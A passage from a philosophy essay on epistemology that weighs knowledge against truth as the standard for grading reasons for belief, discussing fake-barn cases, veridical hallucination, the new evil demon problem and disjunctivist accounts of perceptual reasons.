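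I doubt that the dancer shows this. Mary's line isn't a picture of Churchill at all, whereas Ruth's belief represents the time as 4:30, and would do so even if it were false. A map is a closer comparison. Suppose a surveyor makes two mistakes that happen to cancel out, so that her map of a coastline is accurate. It is still a map of that coast, and sailors can safely use it. We might think less of the surveyor, but it is hard to say that her map misrepresents the coast.

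Simion also argues more directly that a belief which falls short of knowledge is open to criticism *as a belief*, even if we shouldn't criticize the person who holds it. Someone who takes truth as the standard can agree that something went wrong with Ruth's belief but say the fault lies in how she formed it, since a faulty method can still give the right answer.

#### Fake barns

Mary's luck lies in the connection between her thoughts and the line in the sand. Henry's luck is different because he really sees a barn but could easily have looked at one of the nearby barn façades. Simion therefore gives a separate argument about his case.

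Simion thinks that Henry's belief is too risky. If we knew where he was driving, it would be natural to warn him not to trust what looks like a barn. Henry has no purpose in mind, such as buying the barn, for which the belief could be too risky, so it must be too risky to be a good belief. If he were in an ordinary district, he would know that he was looking at a barn, and the belief would not be too risky. She takes this to support the view that a good belief has to be knowledge.

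But the risk here is a risk of being wrong. Most things that look like barns in this district aren't barns, so Henry's experience is already a very bad reason there by the truth standard, and we don't need knowledge to explain the warning. A belief that was too risky also isn't necessarily a failure if it turns out true, just as a drunk driver takes too great a risk but may still get home.

A belief can also have a low risk of error without being knowledge. The belief that a lottery ticket will lose seems to be an example, since its chance of being false is tiny. Simion might reply that risk isn't only a matter of probability. On another account she mentions, a belief is risky if it is false in a possible situation very like the actual one. The lottery belief would then be risky, because a small change in the draw would have made the losing ticket win. But this idea of risk is more controversial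 than the one behind the warning to Henry.

### The case for truth

If these arguments are inconclusive, it counts in favor of the truth standard that it is simpler. To work out t, we only have to find out which beliefs are true. To work out k, we also have to decide which of the true beliefs are knowledge, and philosophers still disagree about whether Henry and the ticket-holders have knowledge.

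Using truth as the standard also makes it easy to explain what is bad about false beliefs. People act on what they believe, and if they are wrong they tend not to get what they want. True beliefs don't have this drawback. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates observes that a guide with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get travellers there as well as one who knows the way. He then suggests that knowledge is better because it lasts, whereas true opinions tend to be lost. But that seems to be a reason to want true beliefs that last.

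The knowledge standard can explain why false beliefs are bad, since they are never knowledge. But it treats false beliefs and luckily true ones as equally bad, which leads to some odd rankings. Suppose beliefs based on one weather station's reports are knowledge 90 per cent of the time and false the other 10 per cent. Beliefs based on another station's reports are knowledge 89 per cent of the time and true by luck the other 11 per cent. On the knowledge standard, the first station is the better source, but I think almost anyone would choose the second, which never misleads people.

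A defender of knowledge could respond by giving luckily true beliefs partial credit. Williamson once wrote, as a rough generalization, that believing something is less appropriate the further one is from knowing it, and a false belief seems further from knowledge than a luckily true one. We could then grade a type of reason by

k(R) + w × (t(R) − k(R)),

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a luckily true belief is worth compared with knowledge. If w is 0, this is the knowledge standard, and if w is 1, it is the truth standard. If w is one half, the second weather station beats the first by 0.945 to 0.9, and the newspaper still easily beats the lottery odds, by about 0.99 to 0.5. In fact any w from about 0.1 to 0.99 gives both of these results.

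This compromise seems more plausible to me than either pure standard, though it is less simple than the truth standard and still relies on judgements about who knows what. To keep a role for knowledge, one only has to claim that it is worth somewhat more than true belief.

### Is the knowledge standard circular?

Another advantage of using truth as the standard is that it avoids a possible circularity. Whether there is a cup on the table doesn't depend on anyone's reasons, but whether Ruth *knows* that there is may well depend on hers. Suppose we say that seeing the cup is a good reason because beliefs based on such experiences tend to be knowledge. A natural explanation of why those beliefs are knowledge and lucky guesses are not is that they are based on good reasons, but that would make our account circular.

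Schmidt (2020), in *The Explanatory Merits of Reasons-First Epistemology*, defends an account of knowledge that would make the circle hard to avoid. In her main example, Klaus goes into his sister Hiltrud's bedroom, hears her snoring, and concludes that she is asleep. On her account, hearing the snoring gives Klaus a reason, and he knows that Hiltrud is asleep because he responds competently to this sufficient reason and his belief is true as a result. If knowledge consists partly in responding to sufficient reasons, it can't also be what makes them sufficient.

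Her main opponent, Clayton Littlejohn, reverses the order in *How and Why Knowledge is First*, arguing that we have no reasons until we know something. Direct knowledge, which we don't infer from anything else, isn't based on reasons. On this view, Klaus simply knows that Hiltrud is snoring, and this knowledge gives him a reason to believe that she is asleep. This avoids the circle because the most basic knowledge doesn't need good reasons.

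A drawback of this reply is that it would limit the knowledge standard to inferences. If Ruth's belief in the cup isn't based on a reason, the standard has nothing to grade in her case, and it wouldn't apply to the experiences of people who perceive or hallucinate. The reply also leaves a question about inferences. Klaus may know without any reason that Hiltrud is snoring, but whether he knows that she is asleep seems to depend on how good a reason her snoring is.

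Schmidt has her own objections. She imagines Blaus, who is like Klaus except that he doesn't consciously hear the snoring. His auditory system reliably produces the belief that Hiltrud is snoring. From his own point of view he believes this for no reason, so Schmidt argues that he can't properly reason from it. Conscious hearing matters because it gives Klaus a reason for his belief.

She also criticizes Littlejohn's claim that a belief is justified because it can provide us with reasons. She thinks the reverse, that a belief can provide reasons because it is justified, just as the premises of an argument can support its conclusion because they are already acceptable. This seems right, but it isn't an objection to the knowledge standard, which grades a reason by the beliefs based on it and not by what those beliefs go on to support. Schmidt notes that her arguments target particular versions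 of the knowledge-first view and that there may be others.

A defender of the knowledge standard has a better answer to the charge of circularity. She can accept that everyone who knows something on the basis of a reason has a good reason, but deny that they know it because the reason is good. Suppose a drug cures a patient's infection. The drug's chemistry cured her, and its effectiveness wasn't a further cause. We call the drug effective because it tends to cure people. Similarly, Ruth may know about the cup because of how her eyes connect her to it, and we may call her experience a good reason because such connections tend to give people knowledge.

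The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar choice about how to explain why knowledge requires justification. Philosophers have traditionally said that justification is part of knowledge. But the requirement might instead hold because justification has to be explained in terms of knowledge.

This answer requires the defender to say either that knowledge comes from something other than good reasons, such as an ability to recognize things, or, as Williamson holds, that it can't be broken down into simpler parts. If Schmidt's account of knowledge is right, neither option is available, and we can at most use the knowledge standard to identify which reasons are good, not to explain why they are good.

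### Beliefs that lead to knowledge later

Some objections apply to any standard based on results. Suppose a mathematician believes a conjecture although all her evidence is against it. Her conviction keeps her working on it for ten years, until she finds a proof. Her belief has led to knowledge that the conjecture is true, but this doesn't make it reasonable for her to have believed it ten years earlier.

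In *Epistemic Normativity Without Epistemic Teleology*, Kiesewetter (2024) presses several objections of this sort against the view that we have an epistemic reason to believe something if and only if, and because, believing it would be valuable. Some philosophers accept the consequences of this view. Brian Talbot, for example, says that if a demon will kill you unless you believe some proposition, you have an epistemic reason to believe it whatever your evidence, because you will then live to form many other good beliefs. Kiesewetter thinks you have no such epistemic reason, and I agree.

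The knowledge standard avoids this objection because k(R) counts only beliefs based on reasons of type R, not what those beliefs lead to. The mathematician first believed the conjecture because she wanted it to be true, and beliefs based on such wishes are hardly ever knowledge. Once she has the proof, her belief is based on it, so the belief counts in favour of proofs, not wishes. The beliefs you would form after surviving the demon don't count in favour of the threat either, since they aren't based on it.

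Grading types does raise a milder form of the same problem, because the successes of some beliefs can make up for the failures of others. Kiesewetter quotes Selim Berker's complaint that goal-based views ignore the "separateness of propositions." Suppose someone believes, of every whole number up to a million, that it isn't prime, because most numbers aren't. There are 78,498 primes in that range, so she is right about 92 per cent of the time. Her reason for believing that 7 isn't prime is therefore fairly good by the truth standard but worthless by the knowledge standard, assuming again that such statistics don't give us knowledge. The knowledge standard handles this case better, but it too would give a bad reason a good grade if we put the reason in the wrong type.

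A harder case is a belief that makes itself true. Suppose you will probably pass an exam if you believe that you will, and probably fail otherwise. Kiesewetter denies that this gives you an epistemic reason to believe that you will pass. But if people believed things because believing them would make them true, their beliefs would mostly be true, so t would be high. Whether k would also be high depends on whether they would *know* that they were going to pass. Perhaps a student would know this if she understood how her confidence affects her performance. Grading types doesn't help here, because the beliefs in question are the successful ones.

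Kiesewetter also asks why these results are valuable. In a doctor's waiting room, you read in a magazine that Stella Starlet, a minor celebrity, has bad skin. The photographs give you excellent reason to believe it, but there seems to be no value in having a true belief about Stella's skin. The knowledge standard rightly gives the photographs a high grade. But if a defender says that reasons matter because knowledge is valuable, she has to find some value even in knowing that Stella has bad skin.

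His most general objection is that the value of a belief is the wrong kind of thing to explain an epistemic reason, because such reasons come from what the belief is about, in this case Stella's skin, and not from the benefits of holding it. He thinks this objection also applies to indirect views, which link reasons to value through something like a general policy. A defender of the knowledge standard can reply that the photographs are your reason, and that k(R) only measures how good they are. That reply is fair if something else, such as evidential support, explains why the photographs are a reason at all, but someone who wants knowledge to explain that too can't give this reply.

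### Respecting truth

Sylvan's more radical response to these problems is that we should respect truth, not promote it. The distinction is familiar from ethics. Someone who respects honesty won't tell a lie just because it would stop two other people from lying. Similarly, someone who respects truth won't believe something against her evidence just because it would lead to more true beliefs later. Nor will she put a cup on the table just to make her belief that there is one there true, although that would also increase the number of true beliefs.

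Kiesewetter admits that this would deal with several of the objections, but he thinks Sylvan needs to explain why, if true belief is good in itself, there is no reason at all to promote it. Even people who think we should respect honesty usually think there is some reason to encourage it. The problem of trivial truths also remains, since we would still have to respect the truth about Stella's skin.

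One answer is that true belief is good only in the way that a good chess move is good, by the standards of a particular activity. That would explain why trivial beliefs can be good and why we have no duty to produce more of them. But you have a reason to make a good chess move only if you have some reason to play chess, and Kiesewetter objects that epistemic reasons don't depend on our having a reason to care about the question.

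This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain why epistemic reasons have authority over us, but less so for someone who only wants to rank those reasons. We can tell that one chess move is better than another without settling whether anyone ought to play chess, and perhaps we can rank reasons by the knowledge they tend to produce without settling why we ought to care about knowing.

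## What is the veridical hallucination objection?

Ranking reasons by the knowledge they tend to produce should put the right reasons near the top, but some cases of hallucination suggest that it doesn't. Suppose that Ruth has a high fever but feels well. She is standing in the kitchen with her eyes open, but her visual system has stopped responding to the room. Instead, her brain produces an experience of a red cup on a table. She thinks she is seeing one, so she believes that there is a red cup on the table. By coincidence, her flatmate has just left a red cup exactly where she seems to see it.

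Ruth is having a veridical (accurate) hallucination. Macpherson, in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Hallucination*, explains the idea with the dagger that Macbeth hallucinates. His experience is inaccurate because there is no dagger in front of him. But his hallucination would have been accurate if, by chance, a real dagger of just that kind had been in just that place. Someone could even arrange the match. If you kept hallucinating the same dagger and described it to a friend, he could find one like it and put it in front of you the next time.

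Because of such cases, Macpherson doesn't define hallucinations as inaccurate experiences. A person who hallucinates has an experience like a perceptual one but doesn't perceive anything by having it. In an illusion, a person perceives something real but gets it partly wrong, as when two lines of equal length look unequal.

### Why Ruth doesn't see the cup

The cup is in front of Ruth's open eyes and looks to her just as it is, yet it seems wrong to say that she sees it. Grice (1961) gave a classic explanation in *The Causal Theory of Perception*. In his example, an expert makes it look to a man as if there is a clock on a shelf, perhaps by stimulating the man's cortex. There really is a clock on the shelf, but things would look the same to the man if somebody moved it or took it away. Grice thinks we would say that the man didn't see the clock, because it played no part in producing his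 impression.

Grice adds a less fanciful example. It looks to you as if there is a pillar some way ahead, and there is one. But a mirror stands between you and that pillar, and it reflects a similar pillar somewhere else. You see the reflected pillar and not the one ahead, although the one ahead is exactly where you think you see a pillar.

An object that a person sees must therefore help to cause her experience. But her eyes and the sun also help to cause it, and she doesn't see them every time she sees a clock. H. H. Price had suggested a way to exclude them: a change in the sun or her eyes would affect all her visual impressions, whereas a change in the clock would affect only some. Grice replies with a case in which several objects are each lit by a separate torch on a dark night. Changing one torch affects how only one object looks, so Price's test doesn't exclude the torch, even when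 it is hidden and we can't see it. Grice concludes that an object we see must cause our impression in the same kind of way that your hand causes yours when you look at it in good light. He leaves it to specialists to discover how that works.

Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, describes people who don't see, even though their surroundings cause them to have a matching experience. In one case, the scene in front of a man is mostly a wizard casting a spell. The spell makes the man hallucinate at random, and by chance he hallucinates that scene. In another, a blind man has electrodes in his brain that give him the experience of a certain landscape whenever a light meter on his head registers enough light. He happens to be facing such a landscape on a bright day.

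Lewis thinks we can't deny that these experiences count as seeing just because they come about in an unusual way, since that would rule out too much. If a few people's visual systems turned out to work on different principles from everyone else's, nobody would conclude that those people can't see. A blind person could also come to see with a prosthetic eye, in which a computer takes signals from a small television camera and stimulates the brain to match.

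How often an experience matches the scene also doesn't determine whether someone is seeing. By extraordinary luck, a person could have only veridical hallucinations for years without ever seeing. If we graded her hallucinations by how her beliefs actually turned out, they would score 1 on the truth standard and 0 on the knowledge standard. Conversely, a prosthetic eye with a loose wire might produce only splotches most of the time, yet its owner sees whenever the wire touches its contact.

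What matters, according to Lewis, is what would have happened if the scene had been different. If Ruth were seeing, a blue cup would have looked blue to her and an empty table would have looked empty. More exactly, when a scene causes a matching experience, the person sees if there is a large range of possible scenes, divided into many groups, that meets two conditions:

1. Any scene in the range would give her an experience that closely matches it.
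2. Scenes from different groups would give her different experiences.

The second condition is needed because some experiences have very little content. The experience of pitch darkness matches any pitch-dark scene, but doesn't help anyone tell one such scene from another. The man with the light meter fails the first condition, because any bright scene would have given him the same experience of a landscape. When that experience happens to match the scene, Lewis calls the match a "lucky accident."

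On this account the difference between seeing and hallucinating is a matter of degree, since the range can be wider or narrower and the match closer or looser. A crude prosthetic eye that could distinguish only a dozen scenes might be a borderline case.

Lewis's account also has a consequence he admits is hard to accept. Suppose a woman's eyes work perfectly and light from a cup causes her experience in the normal way. But a censor is standing by who would have given her the same experience if the scene had been any different. Since the scene is the right one, the censor does nothing. Lewis holds that she is hallucinating, because she has no capacity to tell scenes apart by sight. Many people will still feel that she sees the cup, and that her experience is a perfectly good basis for believing the cup is there. The objection to the knowledge standard is more persuasive in a case like Ruth's,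 in which the cup has nothing to do with the experience.

### Why Ruth doesn't know that the cup is there

Lewis was writing about seeing, but his account also helps to explain why Ruth lacks knowledge. She would have had the same experience, and formed the same belief, if the table had been empty. Her experience did not make her belief more likely to be true.

Grimmelmann (2026), in *Gettier Non-Problems*, describes a similar case. He imagines that he has a high fever and hallucinates his sister talking in front of him, when she is really sitting quietly behind him. His belief that she is in the room is true, but he doesn't know that she is there. His experience is inaccurate because it puts her in the wrong place. In Ruth's case the experience is accurate and the belief is true, but she still doesn't have knowledge.

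Ruth's hallucination, like her stopped clock, is accurate only by luck. The clock would have read 4:30 whatever the time was. But she saw the clock and read it correctly, so she had a fact about her surroundings to go on, that the clock read 4:30. It was only the match between the clock and the time that was lucky. When she hallucinates, the match between her experience and the table is itself lucky, and it is unclear whether she has any fact about her surroundings to go on. Someone might therefore think that her reason was good when she read the clock but not when she hallucinated.

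In unusual cases, a person might gain knowledge of their surroundings from a hallucination. In another of Lewis's cases, a computer monitors a man's brain, predicts what he will hallucinate a few seconds later, and shows a matching picture on a screen in front of him. Lewis denies that the man sees the screen, because his experience and the picture are both effects of his earlier brain states. But because the match is no accident, a reliabilist might say that the man knows what is on the screen. In ordinary life nobody arranges such matches, so a hallucination that matches the person's surroundings does so by luck.

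### The argument

Ruth's reason seems to rate very highly by the knowledge standard, because people who believe what their eyes seem to show them usually have knowledge. Philosophers use the phrase "an experience as of a red cup" for such an experience, whether or not the person is seeing a red cup. Using that phrase, we can set out the objection as follows.

1. According to the knowledge standard, a reason is excellent if beliefs based on reasons of its type are nearly always knowledge.
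2. Ruth's reason for believing that a red cup is there is her experience as of a red cup.
3. Beliefs based on experiences of that type are nearly always knowledge.
4. So, according to the knowledge standard, Ruth's reason is excellent.
5. Anyone who competently bases a belief on an excellent reason has a good ground for it.
6. Ruth has no good ground for believing that a red cup is there.
7. So the knowledge standard is wrong.

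Step 4 follows from the first three premises. The mention of competence in premise 5 excludes people like Miss Improper, who misuse good evidence. Ruth isn't one of them, since she takes her experience at face value, as she would on any other day.

This argument is a reconstruction. The closest published argument is in Hofmann's *Gettier for Justification* (2014), which uses two cases of veridical hallucination against a different target. Some philosophers hold that evidence is what justifies a belief, and that what evidence a person has can depend on things outside her mind. Suppose one of them says the cup's presence is part of Ruth's evidence whenever her experience presents a cup and there is one. Then Ruth has this evidence only by luck. Hofmann argues that a person who has her evidence only by luck isn't justified in believing what it supports, just as a person who is right only by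 luck doesn't know.

Hofmann's argument supports something like premise 6. But he doesn't discuss grading reasons by k(R), and his solution doesn't transfer easily. He would require that a person not possess her evidence by luck. On the statist view assumed in premise 2, Ruth's reason is her experience, and she doesn't possess that by luck, even though its accuracy is lucky.

### A thousand red cups

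Suppose that on 1,000 occasions someone seems to see a red cup on a table and so believes that one is there. On 990 of these occasions, the person sees a cup and knows it is there. On the other ten, the person is hallucinating, but in one of these cases, Ruth's, there happens to be a matching cup on the table.

| Type of reason | Beliefs | True | Knowledge | t | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience as of a red cup | 1,000 | 991 | 990 | 0.991 | 0.99 |
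| Seeing a red cup | 990 | 990 | 990 | 1 | 1 |
| Hallucinating a red cup | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Ruth's reason belongs to both the type in the first row and the type in the last, so the generality problem is acute here. If we choose the wide type, "experience as of a red cup," her reason gets 0.99, the same grade as the reasons of people who see. If we choose the narrow type, "hallucinating a red cup," it gets 0, which makes her experience no better a reason than a horoscope, even though seeing the cup would have seemed the same to her.

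Giving partial credit for beliefs that are true by luck makes almost no difference. If such beliefs are worth half as much as knowledge, Ruth's reason scores 0.9905 under the wide type and 0.05 under the narrow one. The truth standard has the same problem, with scores of 0.991 and 0.1. The knowledge standard therefore does no worse than the truth standard here, but this does little to answer someone who thinks that Ruth has no good ground.

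A type in between doesn't single out anything wrong with Ruth's reason in particular. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 experiences belong to people with high fevers, and that these include all ten hallucinations. For experiences as of a red cup had during a high fever, k is then 10 out of 20, or 0.5. This grade seems sensible for a doctor deciding how far to trust her patients, but it is the same for Ruth as for the ten feverish people who really saw a cup.

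The same will happen with any compromise. If a share *h* of the experiences of some type are hallucinations, and all the others give knowledge, then *k* is 1 − *h* for everybody whose experience is of that type. Ruth's grade falls to 0 only if *h* is 1, that is, only if the type includes nothing but hallucinations. Such a type separates her from people whose experiences she couldn't have told apart from her own.

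The wide type can also seem unfair to people who aren't hallucinating. If hallucinations rose to 400 of the 1,000 experiences, the grade for seeing a cup in broad daylight would drop from 0.99 to 0.6, even for someone with perfect health and eyesight. Perhaps this is right, since she would be lucky not to be hallucinating. But many would say that what she sees is as good a reason as ever, no matter how often other people hallucinate.

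Theories of perception might seem to settle which type is right. On what Macpherson calls the common-kind view, the experience of seeing a cup is of the same mental type as one produced by artificially stimulating the brain in the same way. The two experiences represent the same things, feel the same and differ only in their causes, which suggests the wide type. Other philosophers think that perceiving and hallucinating are fundamentally different, which suggests the narrow type. Brogaard describes one version of their view, on which perception is a relation to external objects and hallucination isn't, even if the person can't tell which one she is having.

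But neither view settles how to classify experiences *as reasons*. Someone who accepts the common-kind view could still sort reasons by how they came about, as Greco does when he says the origin of Maria's apparent memory makes it a bad reason. And someone who thinks seeing and hallucinating are fundamentally different could still say they are similar enough to be equally good reasons, just as a letter and a phone call might be.

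### Does the hallucinator have a good ground?

Premise 6 has intuitive appeal. The cup on the table has nothing to do with Ruth's belief. If you knew about her fever, you would ignore her report and look for yourself. When she recovers and learns what happened, she may well say that she only *thought* she had a reason, as Williams's drinker might say when he learns that his glass contained petrol.

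However, these reactions are weaker evidence than they look. You would disregard Ruth's report because you knew something she didn't. After she recovers, she knows it too, and it then undermines whatever support her experience once gave her. Similarly, a detective who discovers that a witness lied will stop relying on him, but it doesn't follow that believing him earlier was a mistake. The only remaining support for premise 6 is the thought that a good ground for believing a fact should have something to do with that fact.

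The new evil demon problem, on the other side, concerns justification, whereas Descartes's demon threatened our claims to knowledge. Suppose that last night, without Ruth noticing, scientists removed her brain, put it in a vat, and began to feed it the experiences of an ordinary day. This morning she seems to see a red cup and believes that one is there. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the new evil demon hypothesis is that if a person in normal circumstances is justified in believing something, then so is her recently envatted duplicate. Ram Neta and Duncan Pritchard note that many contemporary epistemologists share this intuition. The problem is a standard objection to Williamson's view that only knowledge is fully justified.

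The hypothesis seems to count against the narrow type, which grades the envatted Ruth's reason the same as a horoscope. The wide type gives it 0.99, provided we use the conditions of ordinary life rather than those inside the vat. Reliabilists face the same choice, and Adler (2005) lists "demon worlds" among the standard challenges to their theory.

But the hypothesis is about whether beliefs are justified, while premise 6 is about their grounds. Someone could say that the brain in the vat believes reasonably on the basis of a bad reason, as Sylvan says on behalf of the goal-based view. So the hypothesis refutes premise 6 only if a justified belief must have a good ground. Most philosophers would find that requirement natural. It would be strange to tell Ruth, as a brain in a vat, that she ought to go on trusting her experience but that it gives her beliefs no support.

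A related complaint is that the narrow type makes too much depend on things the believer can't detect. Littlejohn (2020), in *Justification knowledge and normality*, describes an argument that some theories of justification are "too externalist." Suppose each of a person's beliefs looks from the inside like a good candidate for knowledge, she has no sign of trouble, and the process behind the beliefs is reliable in her situation. A "smooth" theory treats her beliefs alike, while a "spotty" theory counts some as justified and others not. Grading by the narrow type is spotty. Ruth's beliefs about the kitchen would get top marks until her fever rose and zero a moment later, with no change she could notice.

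But smoothness can't be all that matters. In a case from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman takes a pill that she knows will change her inner states at random and will probably give her many false perceptual beliefs. By a fluke, it leaves her in the same inner state as someone who knows there is a ceiling overhead. She hardly seems to deserve credit for her resulting belief that there is a ceiling, and she may even deserve blame. Two people can therefore be alike on the inside and differ in how well they believe. But the case doesn't show that Ruth is in the same position as this woman, who knew what the pill would do, because Ruth had no warning of her fever.

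Treating the perceiver and the hallucinator alike can also make the perceiver seem less justified, rather than making the hallucinator seem more justified. Logue (2014), in *But where is a hallucinator's perceptual justification?*, imagines Sam, who sees a red tomato. Sam could have had an experience that seemed the same to her while looking at a white tomato in red light. If we have to treat these experiences alike, it is hard to see why her actual experience supports the belief that the tomato is red any more than the belief that it is white and in red light.

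The knowledge standard answers this puzzle well if we use the wide type. Most people who have such an experience and believe that there is a red tomato in front of them know that there is. Hardly anyone who believed from the same experience that there was a white tomato in red light would know it. The experience is therefore an excellent reason for the first belief and a terrible one for the second. The objection tends to obscure this advantage of the wide type.

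### Three ways to lack a good ground

People who say that Ruth has no good ground might mean that she has no contact with the fact that a cup is there, as she would if she saw it. They might instead mean that nothing reliably links her basis for the belief to a cup being there, or that nothing supports the belief from her own point of view.

Some of these can be present without the others. Henry is in contact with the one real barn, because he sees it, but in his district looking like a barn isn't reliably linked with being one. The man in front of Lewis's computer-controlled screen has a reliable link but doesn't see anything. *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight* gives an example in which only the person's own point of view is missing. While you are under anaesthetic, a neuroscientist implants a device in your brain that registers things you can't consciously see. When you wake up, a doctor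 holds up fingers behind your head, and to your surprise you can reliably guess how many. But from your point of view, you have no more reason to give one answer than another, and the justified response would be to suspend judgement.

| Case | Contact with the fact | Reliable link to it | Support from the person's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth sees the cup | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ruth hallucinates a matching cup | No | Depends on the type | Yes |
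| Henry looks at the real barn | Yes | Not in that district | Yes |
| Lewis's man faces the screen | No | Yes | Yes |
| The patient guesses the number of fingers | Arguable | Yes | No |

The objection works only if premises 5 and 6 are true in the same sense of "good ground." If a good ground has to support the belief from the person's own point of view, premise 5 is plausible but premise 6 is false, because Ruth's experience supports her belief from her point of view just as well as if she had been seeing the cup. The word "hallucination" can obscure this because it suggests someone confused or disturbed.

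If a good ground is one that is reliably linked to the fact, the argument changes its type of reason halfway through. Experiences as of red cups, the wide type, are reliably linked to red cups, so premise 3 is true of them and premise 6 is false. Hallucinations of red cups, the narrow type, have no such link, so premise 6 is true of them. But premise 3 is then false, and it doesn't follow from the knowledge standard that Ruth's reason is excellent. The objector could reply that the link must hold on this particular occasion, and that it doesn't because the cup makes no difference to what Ruth experiences. But this is very close to saying that Ruth has no contact with the cup.

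In the remaining sense, contact with the facts, premise 6 is clearly true, as Grice's and Lewis's cases help to show, and the question is whether to accept premise 5. Excellent reasons of other kinds don't always put people in contact with the facts. On the day the rail company's website was wrong, it was still an excellent reason to believe that the train left at eight, though there was no such fact to be in contact with. If the website was a good ground for that false belief, then a good ground doesn't require contact.

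The objector therefore has to say that perception is special. Perhaps a website gives us evidence from which we work out when the train leaves, whereas seeing a cup presents us with the cup itself. An experience that doesn't do this would then not give us the kind of reason that perception is supposed to give. This view is respectable, but it also casts doubt on premise 2. If seeing the cup gives Ruth a special kind of reason, she may not have that reason when she hallucinates, and it would be a mistake to grade her as if she did. Some replies to the objection argue this way. Others reject premise 6, for example by appealing to the account of justified belief in *Knowledge-first functionalism* (Simion 2019).

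### Does it matter that the cup is there?

The nine people who hallucinate cups on empty tables get the same grades as Ruth, 0.99 under the wide type and 0 under the narrow one, so if the knowledge standard overrates her reason, it also overrates theirs. Why, then, does the objection use a hallucination that happens to be right?

Because Ruth's hallucination matches what is on the table, her belief that a cup is there is true, so whatever is wrong with it must lie in how she came to hold it. If there had been no cup, we might have thought the belief's only fault was that it was false. The match also matters to the factualist, because the fact that a cup is on the table can be someone's reason only if a cup is there. In Ruth's case that fact exists, but it is as useless to her as the photograph in the unopened drawer. The case therefore shows that an experience can be accurate without putting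 a person in possession of the fact that makes it accurate.

But the match doesn't make Ruth's ground worse than that of the other nine. Suppose the table is empty at first, and while she is hallucinating her flatmate quietly puts a red cup in the right place. This changes nothing in her mind or in what is causing her experience. If she had no good ground before, she doesn't gain one when he puts down the cup, and if she had one, it is hard to believe that she loses it.

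This makes premise 6 more controversial than it first seems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Justification* (2015), many approaches allow that a hallucination of a bloody dagger can justify you, misleadingly, in believing that a dagger is there. The entry calls the alternative, that experiences justify beliefs only when we see things as they are, "quite a demanding view." Someone who thinks Macbeth's hallucination gave him a good ground for believing in a dagger can't deny that Ruth has a good ground for believing in the cup.

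## Does the hallucinator lack the reason that the perceiver has?

The objection assumes that Ruth's reason for believing that there is a cup is her experience, which someone who sees a cup could share. Suppose that while Ruth is hallucinating, her neighbour Nadia sees a red cup on her own table. If the two women have different reasons, the excellent grade that Nadia's reason gets under the knowledge standard does not carry over to Ruth's, and the objection's second premise fails. Several philosophers think their reasons do differ, though they disagree about what Nadia has that Ruth lacks.

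### Seeing that a cup is there

John McDowell and Duncan Pritchard hold that Nadia's reason is that she *sees that* there is a red cup on the table. Seeing that something is true is a factive mental state, meaning that a person can be in it only if the thing is true. Ruth isn't in that state, although it seems to her that she is.

Their view is a form of disjunctivism, which says that when it looks to someone as if a cup is there, either she sees that one is there or it merely looks that way. Brogaard (2011), in *Primitive Knowledge Disjunctivism*, distinguishes two versions. Metaphysical disjunctivists say that perceiving and hallucinating are fundamentally different kinds of state, while epistemological disjunctivists say that the perceiver has better evidence. A reply to the objection needs only the epistemological claim.

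McDowell agrees with many of his opponents that nothing beyond a person's ken can improve her standing as a believer. But he denies that this puts Nadia on a level with Ruth, even though everything looks the same to both of them. When Nadia sees the cup, he says, the fact that it is there is "made manifest" to her. That fact belongs to her experience, so it isn't beyond her ken. We would place it outside her point of view only if we had already assumed that her experience stops short of the cup.

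Disjunctivism also blocks a familiar argument for scepticism. If perceivers have no better reasons than hallucinators, and hallucinators don't know what is in front of them, it seems that perceivers don't know either. Reliabilists can block this argument too, by saying that Nadia's belief comes from a reliable process whether or not she can tell. McDowell and Pritchard go further, holding that Nadia can find out by reflection what her reason is.

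If Ruth can't tell that she is hallucinating, it is hard to see how she could lack the reason that Nadia has. Logue (2018), in *World in Mind*, answers that two experiences can be indistinguishable in one direction only. Logue thinks we learn about our experiences by attending to the things we perceive. Nadia attends to the redness of the cup, and so learns that she is having an experience of red. This method fails for Ruth because her experience gives her nothing to attend to. There is a cup in front of her, but she doesn't see it. But a method that fails in bad conditions may still work in good ones. Although a dreamer can't tell that she isn't awake, it doesn't follow that people who are awake can't tell that they are.

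On Logue's own version, what it is like to see red consists in perceiving the redness of something, so a total hallucination has no such character. She is even prepared to defend the claim that there is nothing it is like to have a total hallucination, which is hard to believe of Ruth. Other disjunctivists can reject this claim, but they still need to explain how Nadia can tell that she sees the cup. It is also unclear how much this ability would help her. If a doctor asked both women whether they were hallucinating, both would say no with equal confidence, and Nadia could offer the doctor nothing that Ruth couldn't offer too.

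### The frozen experience

Disjunctivists must also explain why the cup's presence isn't manifest to Ruth, since the cup is there and looks just as it does in her experience. The natural answer is that the cup played no part in producing her experience.

Brogaard describes a case that this answer doesn't cover. Mike is looking at a blue ball when someone gives him a drug that freezes his experience and stops his visual system from taking in anything new. Nobody moves the ball, so Mike's experience remains accurate. The ball also caused that experience, but he is now hallucinating. If a fact is manifest whenever an object causes a matching experience, Mike's hallucination counts as a good case, which Brogaard thinks is plainly wrong.

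We might add that a good experience must be *safe*, meaning that it couldn't easily have been inaccurate. Mike's experience fails this test because he could easily have turned his head and gone on seeming to see a ball that was no longer in front of him. It passes if someone has tied him down, so we might also require that his experience would change if the ball were gone. Brogaard imagines that Alice is ready to give Mike an antidote as soon as the ball is no longer in front of him. His experience then passes both tests, but it still seems defective.

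Brogaard concludes that good perceptual experiences are a basic kind of knowledge, which she calls "primitive knowledge." A person can have it without forming a belief, and it may be impossible to break down into simpler conditions. This gives the right verdict on Mike, but it uses the idea of knowledge to say which experiences are good. Other philosophers use knowledge more directly, as a condition on having reasons at all.

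### Evidence as knowledge

If Williamson is right that a person's evidence is what she knows, then Nadia's evidence includes the fact that there is a cup on her table, but Ruth's evidence doesn't include the fact that there is one on hers.

He supports the view with an example about a film of someone drawing balls from a bag and putting each one back. You have watched many draws, all red. Before seeing the next draw, you justifiably and correctly believe that it was red too. Your evidence seems consistent with the next ball having been black, but not with the first ball having been black. If justified true beliefs were evidence, your evidence would rule out both. So a belief can be true and justified without adding to your evidence, because you don't yet know that it is true.

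Ruth's belief about the cup is true and may well be justified. If that were enough for her to possess the fact, she would have it as a reason, just as Nadia does. To distinguish their reasons, we need a condition on possessing a fact that Ruth fails to meet.

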